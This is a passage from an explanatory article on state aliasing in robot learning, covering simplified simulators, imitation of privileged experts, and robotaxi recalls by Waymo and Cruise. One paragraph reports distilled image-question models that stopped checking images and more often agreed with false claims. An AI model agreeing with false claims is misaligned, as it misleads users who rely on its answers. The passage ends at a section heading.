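A simulated test shows more clearly what each prediction contributes. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot with a 29-number state has to walk through a maze, and the training simulator again contains only a moving point. Policies trained without any correction learned to cut corners, so the legged robot hit the corners. On the longer of two mazes, with ten seeds per method, ASTRA succeeded in 40 per cent of trials. It succeeded in 35 per cent without the prediction of its own next summary, and in 29 per cent without the reward prediction. NAS, which lacks both, succeeded in 27 per cent. When the robot's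 legs were 25 per cent longer than those in the data, it completed the simpler maze in 65 per cent of trials with ASTRA and 21 per cent with direct transfer.

For the real maze, the researchers recorded 50 runs of the NAO and turned them into 200 by rotating and shifting the paths. For ball-kicking, they recorded 200 runs with randomly chosen actions. Beyond a certain amount, more data helped little. In AntMaze, doubling the number of runs from 150 to 300 improved the success rate by less than 10 per cent.

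### What the past can reveal

History helps with the unsteady NAO because its recent velocities show the sharp turn that caused the problem. Friction can also show up in the history if the robot keeps moving less far than commanded. But a wet patch two metres ahead doesn't affect the robot's history until the robot steps on it, so no summary of that history can distinguish a wet floor ahead from a dry one.

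*Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) formalizes this condition. A POMDP is "m-step decodable" if the most recent m steps of history are enough to recover the hidden state, so an agent needs to remember only those steps. Some hidden states can't be recovered this way. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two real states share the description B, and the agent can repeat an action that keeps it in B for any number of steps. To know which of the two real states it is in, the agent must remember where it was before it entered B, however long ago that was.

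The simulator must also reproduce the trace, or the policy can't learn what it means. In *EIDA*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a wheeled Jackal robot on 100 simulated obstacle courses. Some policies received only the current velocity, while others also received the previous five readings. The table shows the success rates without a planned route.

| Training simulator | Current velocity only | With five earlier readings |
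|---|---|---|
| Standard motion model | 71.7% | 70.7% |
| Motion and velocity readings fitted to the target robot | 73.3% | 81.7% |

In the standard simulator, the current velocity and the command determine the next movement, so earlier readings add nothing. In the fitted simulator, the robot's response also depends on its recent commands, and earlier velocities contain information about those commands. When the policies had a planned route to follow, adding the earlier readings raised success by 2.3 points with the standard simulator and by 10.7 with the fitted one. These comparisons are quite noisy, since success rates for the standard version without a route varied by almost 6 points between training seeds.

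ASTRA has a similar limitation because its correction comes from recorded runs. If the NAO never stepped on a wet patch in those runs, the network has no example of a slip or what happens after it.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that history may not be enough if the simulator leaves out too much. They saw signs of this when they trained a simulated humanoid to walk. Their crudest simulator treated the upper body as one rigid piece and left out the arms, the torso and the centre of mass. With policies trained in it by direct transfer, domain randomisation or COMPASS, the robot fell within 63 time steps. ASTRA kept the robot upright for longer, but restoring the full body to the simulator made every method more stable. The researchers conclude that keeping the essential information works best, although they can't tell in advance how much simplification is acceptable.

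The researchers list two other limits. An engineer must know the map φ, so the method suits quantities such as position and velocity better than raw camera images. The method also needs a substantial amount of real data. The walking humanoid fell over immediately when it took random actions, so the researchers had to collect its data with a policy that could already walk to some extent.

### When a simulator without legs works better

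In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found that leaving the legs out of the simulation can nevertheless be better for navigation.

Each policy was trained to guide a four-legged robot to given coordinates in unfamiliar buildings. Once a second, the policy received a depth image and the goal's position relative to the robot, and chose a forward, sideways and turning velocity. In the simpler simulation, the robot moved instantly to the place where that velocity would take it, unless an obstacle was in the way. In the detailed simulation, a controller drove the leg joints while the simulator calculated forces and contacts 240 times a second.

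The researchers compared the two approaches for three robot models in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson. The policies trained without legs usually did better, even when they had to control simulated legs in the test. For the A1 robot in iGibson, policies trained without legs reached the goal in 62 per cent of runs, compared with 24 per cent for policies trained with legs.

The researchers then tested policies on a real Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in a furnished office lobby. Each row of the table covers 15 runs, with each of three training seeds tested once on the same five routes. The last column counts how often the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

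| Training simulation | Success | Commands per run | Near-collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, with legs | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| iGibson, with legs | 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Habitat, without legs | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Habitat, without legs, with measured motion noise | 100% | 22.7 | 2.8 |

Truong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, training is faster without legs. In a separate comparison, three days of training without legs provided about 500 million steps of experience, while seven days with legs provided about 50 million. Second, policies trained with legs adapted to inaccurate details of the simulated physics. A1 policies trained with legs in Habitat succeeded in 49.8 per cent of runs there but only 22.3 per cent in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. Spot's own controller is secret, so the researchers couldn't have simulated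 it accurately. The lobby tests don't separate the two causes, because the policies trained with legs had both less experience and the wrong controller.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a policy would benefit from knowing the joint positions, because none of the policies received them, even when the simulator calculated them. Postures were therefore aliased in both versions, which differed in whether the simulator modelled the effects of posture.

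Leaving out those effects was safe because Spot's controller largely cancels them, keeping the robot balanced and moving the legs so that the body follows the commanded velocity. Truong and colleagues checked this by comparing commanded and actual velocities in 6,000 trials. When the robot moved in several directions at once, the average error was at most 0.004 metres per second both forwards and sideways, with standard deviations of 0.054 and 0.065 respectively. The maximum commanded speed was 0.5 metres per second. Two Spots with different leg positions will therefore end up in nearly the same place after the same command, so the best command is usually the same for both. The policy also receives a new image and goal position every second, so it can correct small errors before they build up.

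The NAO's walking is less reliable. Deng and colleagues mention slipping feet, delayed motors and poor estimates of the robot's position. Such a robot's posture can still affect where its body goes, and the simulator has to represent that effect in some way.

Truong and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks that a robot can perform through high-level commands carried out by a dependable controller. They say that learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers still requires detailed simulation.

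The same reasoning can apply to images. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022), robots searched real homes for household objects. A system that converted camera images into a labelled map before planning succeeded in 90 per cent of trials, compared with 81 per cent in simulation. The success rate of a network that chose actions directly from the images fell from 77 per cent in simulation to 23 per cent in real homes. The map leaves out most visual detail, including differences between simulated and real images, but keeps the layout of the home, which the robot needs to plan its route.

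### How much of the motion to keep

A simulator that leaves out a robot's legs or wheels may still need to model how its body speeds up and slows down. Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, trained a wheeled robot that chose a new velocity three times a second without stopping. In one version of the simulator, velocity changed instantly. A policy trained in that version succeeded in 98 per cent of runs there, but in only 0.8 per cent when the simulated robot moved realistically. A policy trained with realistic motion succeeded in 97.4 per cent.

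The real robot succeeded in 20 per cent of runs without the motion model and 40 per cent with it. Each policy had only 20 runs, so the difference is four successes. The low rate with the motion model shows that other important differences between the simulator and reality remained.

The time between commands helps explain why simulating motion as instantaneous did so little harm to Spot and so much here. Suppose a robot starts from rest and accelerates evenly, taking 0.3 seconds to reach the commanded speed. Over one second, it covers 85 per cent of the distance it would have covered had it reached that speed instantly. Over a third of a second, it covers only 55 per cent. When commands follow each other quickly, the robot's current speed and acceleration strongly affect where it goes next, so a simulator that ignores them treats situations with very different outcomes as the same.

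Bono and colleagues fixed this without simulating motors or friction. They described the combined behaviour of the robot and its controller with eight parameters, which they estimated from recorded movements. Qian and colleagues did something similar for the Go2, a four-legged robot. Their simulator is two-dimensional and has no legs, but they fitted its motion to about 44 minutes of data from the real robot. The resulting policy, which also received earlier velocity readings, reached its goal without a collision in all 20 real trials, compared with 4 for a policy trained with the standard motion model and only the current velocity.

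Simplifying a simulator does not always make learning easier. *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (2025) used a soccer simulator that represents robots as rectangles and does not model how they push each other when they collide. In the simulator's first version, agents failed to learn teamwork or even simple individual skills.

### Training in several coarse simulators

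In *From Abstraction to Reality*, which describes the TIAMAT research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA, Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025) go further and propose training robots in many crude simulators, with only limited use of detailed ones. They argue that detailed simulators are slow and make policies more likely to rely on quirks of the simulated physics, citing the study by Truong and colleagues as evidence for the second point. They hypothesise that an agent trained in varied simulators will learn what those simulators have in common. For example, all doors provide access, even though they look different from place to place.

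Noorani and colleagues set out a plan and don't report any experiments. Fourteen teams are to transfer skills between simulators in the first 18-month phase and to real robots in the second. In the final test, each team will have eight hours to adapt a Go2 to unfamiliar terrain.

Using several simulators could reduce aliasing if one of them includes a feature that another leaves out and the agent receives that feature as an input. It would not help with a feature missing from all of them.

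## Learning from an expert who sees more than the agent

A simulator contains a complete record of its world, including details that the agent never receives. Engineers often use this record to build an expert, a program that chooses actions based on the true position of every object. The agent then learns to copy those actions using only camera images or other limited inputs. Researchers often call this "learning by cheating", as Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) note in *LEAD*. It avoids the slow process of discovering good behaviour from images by trial and error.

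Copying an expert who sees more than the agent can cause aliasing even if the simulator leaves nothing out, because the expert acts on a variable the agent can't see. Unlike the car trained without ambulances, this agent encounters during training all the situations it can't tell apart. Its learned behavior depends on what the expert did in each.

### What the agent copies

Suppose that several real states s share the agent's state z, and that the expert takes action a in state s with probability e(a | s). The agent can have only one set of action probabilities, p(a), for all of these states. Imitation training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which measures how badly p predicts the expert's actions:

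−Σ_s P(s | z) Σ_a e(a | s) log p(a)

As before, P(s | z) is the training weight. Since p(a) is the same for every s, the expression can be rearranged:

−Σ_a q(a) log p(a), where q(a) = Σ_s P(s | z) e(a | s)

When several real states look the same to the agent, the imitation loss is smallest if the agent's action probabilities equal the average of the expert's across those states, weighted by how often each state occurred in training. The agent therefore learns that average. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves this and calls the difference between the expert's policy and the agent's the "imitation gap".

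Q-learning averages values over merged states, so one large penalty can outweigh many small ones, whereas imitation averages the expert's actions and ignores the penalties. Suppose an ambulance is behind the agent in 10 per cent of the training visits, and the expert, who can see it, pulls over only then. The imitator pulls over 10 per cent of the time, whether or not an ambulance is there. With the earlier penalties of 100 for blocking an ambulance and 1 for pulling over, its average penalty is 9.1. A Q-learner trained on the same encounters would pull over every time, for a penalty of 1.

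If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, and training minimises the squared error, the agent learns the average of the expert's actions across situations it cannot tell apart. If the expert steers left around an obstacle in one such situation and right in another, the agent could learn to drive straight into it.

### Four doors

Weihs and colleagues designed a game to show how badly learning from such an expert can go. Door 1 has a reward of 1, but it opens only with a ten-symbol code, which is the same in every episode. Doors 2, 3 and 4 open without a code. One of them, chosen at random each episode, has a reward of 2, and the other two have a reward of −2. The expert knows which door has the reward of 2 and opens it immediately.

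The agent can't tell the three versions of the game apart, so they share one state, and each has a training weight of one third. Averaging the expert's choices gives doors 2, 3 and 4 a probability of one third each. The agent's expected reward is:

⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × (−2) = −⅔

An agent that doesn't know which door is safe does best by entering the code for door 1 to earn a reward of 1. The expert never opens door 1, so the imitator never does either.

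Now suppose that a sign names the safe door, and that reading it reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that read the sign first could get a reward of 1.9 every time. The expert already knows which door is safe and never reads the sign, so an agent trained to imitate the expert learns never to read it either. More demonstrations won't change that. Memory doesn't help either, because the agent has nothing useful to remember until it reads the sign.

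Weihs and colleagues tested 15 training methods on the original game without a sign. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and trained for about 300,000 steps. The scores below estimate the best result from trying ten of those combinations.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (copies the expert's actions) | −0.60 |
| DAgger (the expert also labels states the agent reaches by itself) | −0.59 |
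| Behaviour cloning, then reinforcement learning | −0.17 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 |

Behaviour cloning scored close to the −0.67 expected from averaging. Reinforcement learning scored 0, the score for choosing door 1 and entering a wrong code. There are 59,049 possible codes, and 300,000 steps allow only about 27,000 full attempts.

ADVISOR, the researchers' own method, trains an extra output of the network purely by imitation and checks how closely that output matches the expert's action in each state. The agent imitates the expert where the match is close and learns mainly from reward elsewhere. The match is poor when the agent chooses a door, so rewards can teach it to avoid the risky ones. Once the agent has chosen door 1, the expert can presumably supply the code, which the agent can memorise because it never changes. Two versions of ADVISOR that began with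 pure imitation scored only −0.13 and −0.10.

The researchers also tested the unread-sign problem in another form. An agent had to cross a dark grid full of lava and could press a switch to turn on the lights. The expert knew the map and never used the switch. In the version where the lights stayed on after one press, ADVISOR scored 0.8 out of 1, while every other method, including reinforcement learning alone, scored 0.

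Weihs and colleagues built these tasks to expose the imitation gap, so the results don't show how large it usually is. On two standard navigation tasks in simulated homes, the results were less one-sided. When the agent had to reach given coordinates, imitation succeeded in 76.7 per cent of trials, reinforcement learning in 79.0 and ADVISOR in 88.2. When it had to find a named type of object, imitation succeeded in 13.6 per cent, reinforcement learning in 31.6 and ADVISOR in 29.9.

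Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call experts of this kind "impossibly good" in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*. They set out conditions an expert must meet for the agent to learn its best available policy from advice alone. If the expert doesn't meet these conditions, the agent also has to learn from rewards.

### When to copy and when to use trial and error

Copying the expert can still be the better choice when the agent's observations nearly reveal the hidden state. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) compared DAgger with reinforcement learning on three simulated walking tasks. When the simulated movements were not random, DAgger gave the best results on all three and took less time. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added noise to the motors, and reinforcement learning eventually did better.

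Their explanation is that, without noise, each new observation narrows down the hidden state and the uncertainty stays low. Motor noise keeps creating new uncertainty, which a longer record of the past can't remove. They also found that the best expert to copy in a noisy environment could be one trained with even more noise. Such an expert's actions may vary less between similar states, so averaging them does less harm. The analysis assumes that the observations give a lot of information about the hidden state, so it doesn't cover tasks like the doors, where the agent may have to search for information.

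Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) tested agents on a task of that kind in *RAIL*. The agent starts in the middle of a grid and has to reach one of the four corners, but only the expert knows which. Agents trained by behaviour cloning succeeded in 24 per cent of trials, about the same as picking a corner at random. Agents trained by reinforcement learning from their own observations succeeded every time, since they could check one corner after another. Cloned agents that were given the expert's information matched or came close to the expert, so the missing information was the main cause of the cloned agents' failures.

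Engineers can also avoid the problem by limiting the information the expert receives. RAIL trains the expert on a summary of what both it and the agent can observe. The expert then has to search the corners itself, and an agent using the same policy succeeded in every trial.

Nguyen and colleagues did something similar for driving in CARLA. They stopped the existing expert from reacting to road users outside the student's camera view and made it more cautious in situations that are hard to judge from sensors, such as heavy rain. On long routes, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100, while the expert's own score stayed the same. On much shorter routes, the student improved only from 83.6 to 84.9. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the camera limits from that of the extra caution.

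An expert that performs better can produce worse students. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find as many objects of a given type as possible in simulated homes. One expert knew where every object was, and another had to search room by room. The fully informed expert performed better, but its students found 65.5 per cent of the reachable objects within 2,000 steps, compared with 72.7 per cent for students of the searching expert. Because the fully informed expert already knew where the objects were, it never demonstrated how to choose where to look without that knowledge. The comparison covered only ten homes, none of which were used in training.

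In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), Dai, Chen and colleagues report the same loss of information-gathering in models that answer questions about images. The teacher received an enlarged view of the relevant part of each image, so it never needed to zoom in. The student saw the whole image but learned to answer as confidently as the teacher. Before this training, the model used its zoom tool on every question. Four published versions of the student used it on 7 to 59 per cent of questions. These versions also agreed with false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model.

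### Two hotels and a hidden number of rooms

An imitator with accurate action probabilities can still behave very differently depending on how it uses them. Zhu and Chang (2026) studied this in *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails*, using a simulation of two competing hotels with 100 rooms each. On each of 30 days, each hotel chooses one of seven prices between 100 and 220. Hotel B follows a fixed rule that depends on the days left, the state of the market and how many rooms it still has. The goal is for hotel A to learn to price the same way.

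Hotel A can see its own rooms and bookings, the state of the market and hotel B's last three prices, but not how many rooms hotel B has left. The same visible state can therefore correspond to several inventories at hotel B, and so to several correct prices. The researchers trained one model to predict hotel B's price from what hotel A could see, and another that also received hotel B's inventory. Adding the inventory raised accuracy from 76.91 to 95.47 per cent, so most of the first model's errors came from lacking that information.

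Suppose hotel B, in one visible state, has many rooms left half the time, a moderate number 30 per cent of the time and few 20 per cent of the time. These frequencies are invented, but the prices follow an example by Zhu and Chang. Hotel A can either sample a price from the learned probabilities or always choose the most likely price.

| Hotel B's rooms | Share of visits | Correct price | Wrong when sampling | Wrong when always choosing 120 |
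|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 50% | 120 | 50% | 0% |
| Moderate | 30% | 140 | 70% | 100% |
| Few | 20% | 160 | 80% | 100% |
| All visits | 100% | | 62% | 50% |

Always choosing 120 is right more often than sampling. In general, the most likely action is correct with probability max q(a), while sampling is correct with probability Σ q(a)², which is never higher. But over many visits, sampling reproduces hotel B's mix of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, while the other policy never charges 140 or 160.

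Zhu and Chang measured this trade-off in a companion paper, *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (2026). Choosing the most likely price matched hotel B's price 78.14 per cent of the time, while sampling matched it 69.50 per cent. They then compared how often each hotel used each price and added up the differences, which gives a total of 0 if the two patterns are identical and 2 if they have no price in common. The total was 0.0323 when choosing the most likely price and 0.0183 when sampling.

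Both totals are small, probably because the most likely price varies between visible states and many of the distortions cancel out. The effect was much larger in the other paper's simulated advertising auction, where the expert adjusted its bids to a budget the agent couldn't see.

| Policy | Lowest bid (0.45) | Middle bid (0.95) | Total difference from expert | Value per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
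| Expert | 11.6% | 42.6% | – | 0.482 |
| Sampling | 11.2% | 43.2% | 0.013 | 0.467 |
| Likeliest bid | 0.9% | 60.3% | 0.355 | 0.475 |

Choosing the most likely bid almost eliminated the lowest bid but earned slightly more than sampling. The policy of choosing the most likely price also earned more per room than hotel B did. Whether the distorted pattern is a failure therefore depends on the goal. Zhu and Chang wanted the agent to preserve the expert's way of pricing, but an owner interested only in revenue might not object.

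In the hotel simulation, imitation did better than trial and error. An agent that sampled from the copied prices earned about 108 per available room, while one trained only on revenue with PPO earned about 94. The comparison is limited because the market is artificial and hotel B never changes its rule. A real competitor might respond to hotel A's prices, which would change the pattern worth copying.

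### Scattered errors and repeated errors

The imitator at the four doors can also either sample or take the most likely action. If it samples, it opens doors 2, 3 and 4 equally often. When door 4 is safe, it opens that door in a third of episodes, and nobody can predict which ones. If it always takes the most likely action, small chance effects in training determine which of the three equally likely doors it opens. If they favour door 2, the agent always opens door 2 and succeeds only when that door is safe.

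Both agents have the same merged state, the same learned probabilities and the same average reward of −⅔. If a tester replayed one episode many times with door 4 as the safe door, the agent that samples would occasionally succeed, while the other would fail the same way every time. Further training wouldn't remove either kind of error, because the expert's average choice would stay the same.

When the merged situations are not equally common, taking the most likely action concentrates the errors in the rarer ones. In the ambulance example, ambulances appear in 10 per cent of visits and the expert usually continues, so an imitator that takes the most likely action always continues. It blocks every ambulance, and its average penalty is 10, compared with 9.1 for sampling.

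Repeating one choice can also work much better than sampling. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a line with a goal at one end, and only the expert knows which end. Suppose the line has ten cells on each side and the agent can see one cell ahead. An agent that imitates the expert gives left and right equal probabilities until it sees an end. If it samples a direction at every step, it takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal. If it always goes right until it sees the end, and turns back when the goal isn't there, it takes 19 on average.

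## Robotaxis that misread a situation on public roads

Robotaxis on public roads have made errors that look like state aliasing. Most of the evidence comes from recall reports, which companies file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they find a safety defect. These reports usually describe what a car did in more detail than what its software had registered.

These cases are only loosely comparable to the earlier ones, because neither Waymo nor Cruise ran its cars on a single policy trained only in a simulator. Their software used separate parts to detect objects, predict movements and choose a response, and it had been used extensively in real traffic. When NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025, it noted that the company's system had driven more than 160 million kilometres. Nobody outside the companies can work out training weights for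 such a system. Aliasing can still occur, however, because each part of the software passes a simplified description to the next, and two different situations can end up with the same description.

### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the central turning lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

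Waymo attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's future motion. The error could occur when the rearmost axle of a towed vehicle was steered well to one side, so that the vehicle stayed at an angle instead of following the tow truck's path. The software apparently did not distinguish this from an ordinary tow. It may have predicted that the pickup would fall in behind the tow truck, which would have cleared the lane, but this is a guess, because the report does not give the predicted path and marks the cause as not reported.

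The second collision makes bad luck a less likely explanation. If random noise made a Waymo car misjudge a truck like this once in 100 encounters, the chance that the next car would also hit the truck would still be 1 per cent after the first collision. But if the software in both cars reduces the scene to the same internal description, and that description leads to a wrong prediction, the second car will fail for the same reason as the first unless it approaches differently.

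Two collisions are therefore much more likely if the cars shared an error. The size of the difference depends on the 1 per cent figure, which is invented, and on how many other Waymo cars passed the truck safely, which the report doesn't mention. An ordinary programming mistake would also repeat from car to car, so the evidence for merged situations in particular comes from Waymo's description of the defect, which twice calls the towed vehicle's unusual position persistent. A car approaching from behind would have had many readings of that position, and independent errors in those readings would tend to cancel out.

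Waymo updated the software on all 444 affected systems between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, without replacing any sensors. Either the new software uses a difference that the sensors were already registering, or it is more cautious around towed vehicles in general. The report doesn't specify which. Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare. It filed the recall after five discussions with NHTSA.

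In a related failure in San Francisco in March 2023, a Cruise car ran into an articulated bus that had pulled out in front of it. The bus's rear section blocked the car's view of the front section. The software assumed that the front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed down. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that April, traces the fault to a software release in January. Although the front section was hidden, the rear section was visibly slowing down, so the software had the evidence it needed but relied on its assumption about the front.

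### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline. The times below are in seconds from the Cruise car's first contact with the pedestrian.

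| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car begins tracking the pedestrian |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −2.0 | The car loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | The car classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
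| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The side-impact label determined the car's response. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (November 2023) explains that one subsystem detected collisions and chose whether to pull over or stay put, based on a few characteristics such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The subsystem could therefore register a person knocked aside by the car and a person trapped beneath it as the same event, even though pulling over would clear the road in the first case and drag the person along it in the second.

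Exponent's findings give a fairly good idea of where the distinction was lost, which the public can't find out for most of these incidents. The car's body blocked the lidar's view of the impact area, but a wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them. The distinction was therefore present in the camera images but missing from the description that the collision subsystem acted on. Exponent found no hardware or software fault.

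Like the agent in the corridor, the car could also have used its recent history to tell the two situations apart, but its software didn't keep the information it needed. The car had tracked the pedestrian for about 36 seconds, and she had vanished a moment before an impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes the car as having in essence forgotten her.

A map error also contributed. According to Cruise, the car was already in the outermost lane, but its map did not show this. If the car had registered its true position, it would have had less reason to pull over.

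Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian in the first impact, but Koopman, citing Exponent's analysis, argues that the car would have missed her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. He also argues that the danger was visible earlier. Almost five seconds before the impact, the paths that the car predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not consider that possibility. The car treated a pedestrian about to be hit in the next lane like one waiting there safely, although it was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan and needed only those two to tell the situations apart.

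Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Engineers who regard a situation that way are unlikely to give it much weight in training or testing. After the crash, Cruise searched its driving records, ran simulations of comparable collisions, and estimated that one with a risk of serious injury could recur every 16 million to 160 million kilometres. Waymo's fleet was covering about 3.2 million kilometres a week in late 2025, and a fleet of that size would reach those distances in 5 to 50 weeks.

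Cruise recalled 950 systems and changed the collision subsystem. It reported that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. As with the pickup, this could mean that the new software recognises a person under the car or simply that it stays put more often. Koopman recommends that after hitting a pedestrian, the car wait for a remote worker to check before it moves, which doesn't depend on the software recognising the person. In this crash, remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly.

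The fix has no long track record on public roads. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had ceased business operations.

### Stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and drivers must wait. A stopped bus without these signals can be the same size and in the same place, but drivers may pass it.

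In September 2025, a Waymo car in the Atlanta area drove around a school bus that was displaying its lights and stop sign while students were getting off. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and sign were not visible from there. On that account, the signals were a hidden variable because of the car's position rather than its software. This explains the start of the manoeuvre better than the rest, because NHTSA describes the car passing the extended stop arm on the left side of the bus, where the sign would presumably have come into view.

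Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a different cause for a series of later incidents, in which cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus and then set off again while its signals were still active. Waymo's software avoids getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and began moving it out of the way.

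This is partly a failure to tell situations apart, because the software made the same judgement about a bus waiting for children as it would about a bus waiting for the car to move. But the car had already stopped for the bus, so the software had detected at least some of the difference, and a second rule then overrode the first. Waymo changed the priorities so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outranks staying still for a school bus with active signals. The report mentions other, unspecified improvements around school buses, but does not claim that the software became better at judging what a bus driver intends to do.

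Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles the next month. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The Austin school district disagreed and told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo had reported making software updates. The district also asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, but the company "respectfully declined", according to the district's police chief, quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Waymo replied that its cars have one-twelfth as many pedestrian-injury crashes as human drivers. That figure measures overall safety, and a car can be very safe on average yet repeat the same error whenever a particular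 situation arises.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had another cause. A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

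The question shows that Waymo's software could represent this distinction, even if it couldn't always tell which case applied. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also recommended that agents with blind spots ask for help, assuming that the human sees what the agent cannot. Here the human gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's remedy had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.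 If many of them resemble the one in January, a new order of priority would not have prevented them, because the car's software no longer classified what was in front of it as a bus with active signals.

### Emergency crews, closed roads and floods

Robotaxis have interfered with emergency services. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the agency found a pattern of such interference and demanded a solution from the manufacturers. Austin's dashboard lists 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including cars that ignored directions from police officers (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In November 2026, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) described a video of a Waymo car in San Francisco trying to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

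Behaviour alone can't establish that these incidents are real cases of the ambulance example. When a car blocks an ambulance, its software may have classified the ambulance as a van, or it may have classified it correctly but the car had no room to move. A count of incidents doesn't separate these causes, and neither does a video, which shows where the car went but not how its software had classified the police cars.

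In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because its cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes the planned remedy as software that detects when the car is in such a zone and avoids entering one. This suggests that the earlier software could not reliably tell a closed stretch of freeway from an open one. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the update. The restriction did not require the software to tell the two apart, because it kept the cars away from both.

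The May recall concerned flooded roads. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads a car may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. In this case the defect was in the software's response to a hazard it had detected.

### Emergency vehicles in driving simulators

Some current driving simulators include emergency vehicles, but an agent trained in them may still be unable to recognise one. SIREN-Bench has ambulances but labels them as cars. In Gigaflow or Gigapixel, an ambulance would be a large box like any other.

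School buses pose the same problem. Gigapixel leaves out vehicle lights and represents a bus with the same box whether its stop arm is out or folded away. An agent could encounter thousands of stationary buses in Gigapixel without being able to learn which ones it must wait for.

Waymo's reports on the pickup and the school buses don't describe the simulators Waymo uses. For school buses, the company has also turned to real recordings. In the reply that Koopman quotes, Waymo mentions working with the Austin school district to collect data on the buses' light patterns.

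## When merged states cause systematic errors, random errors or none

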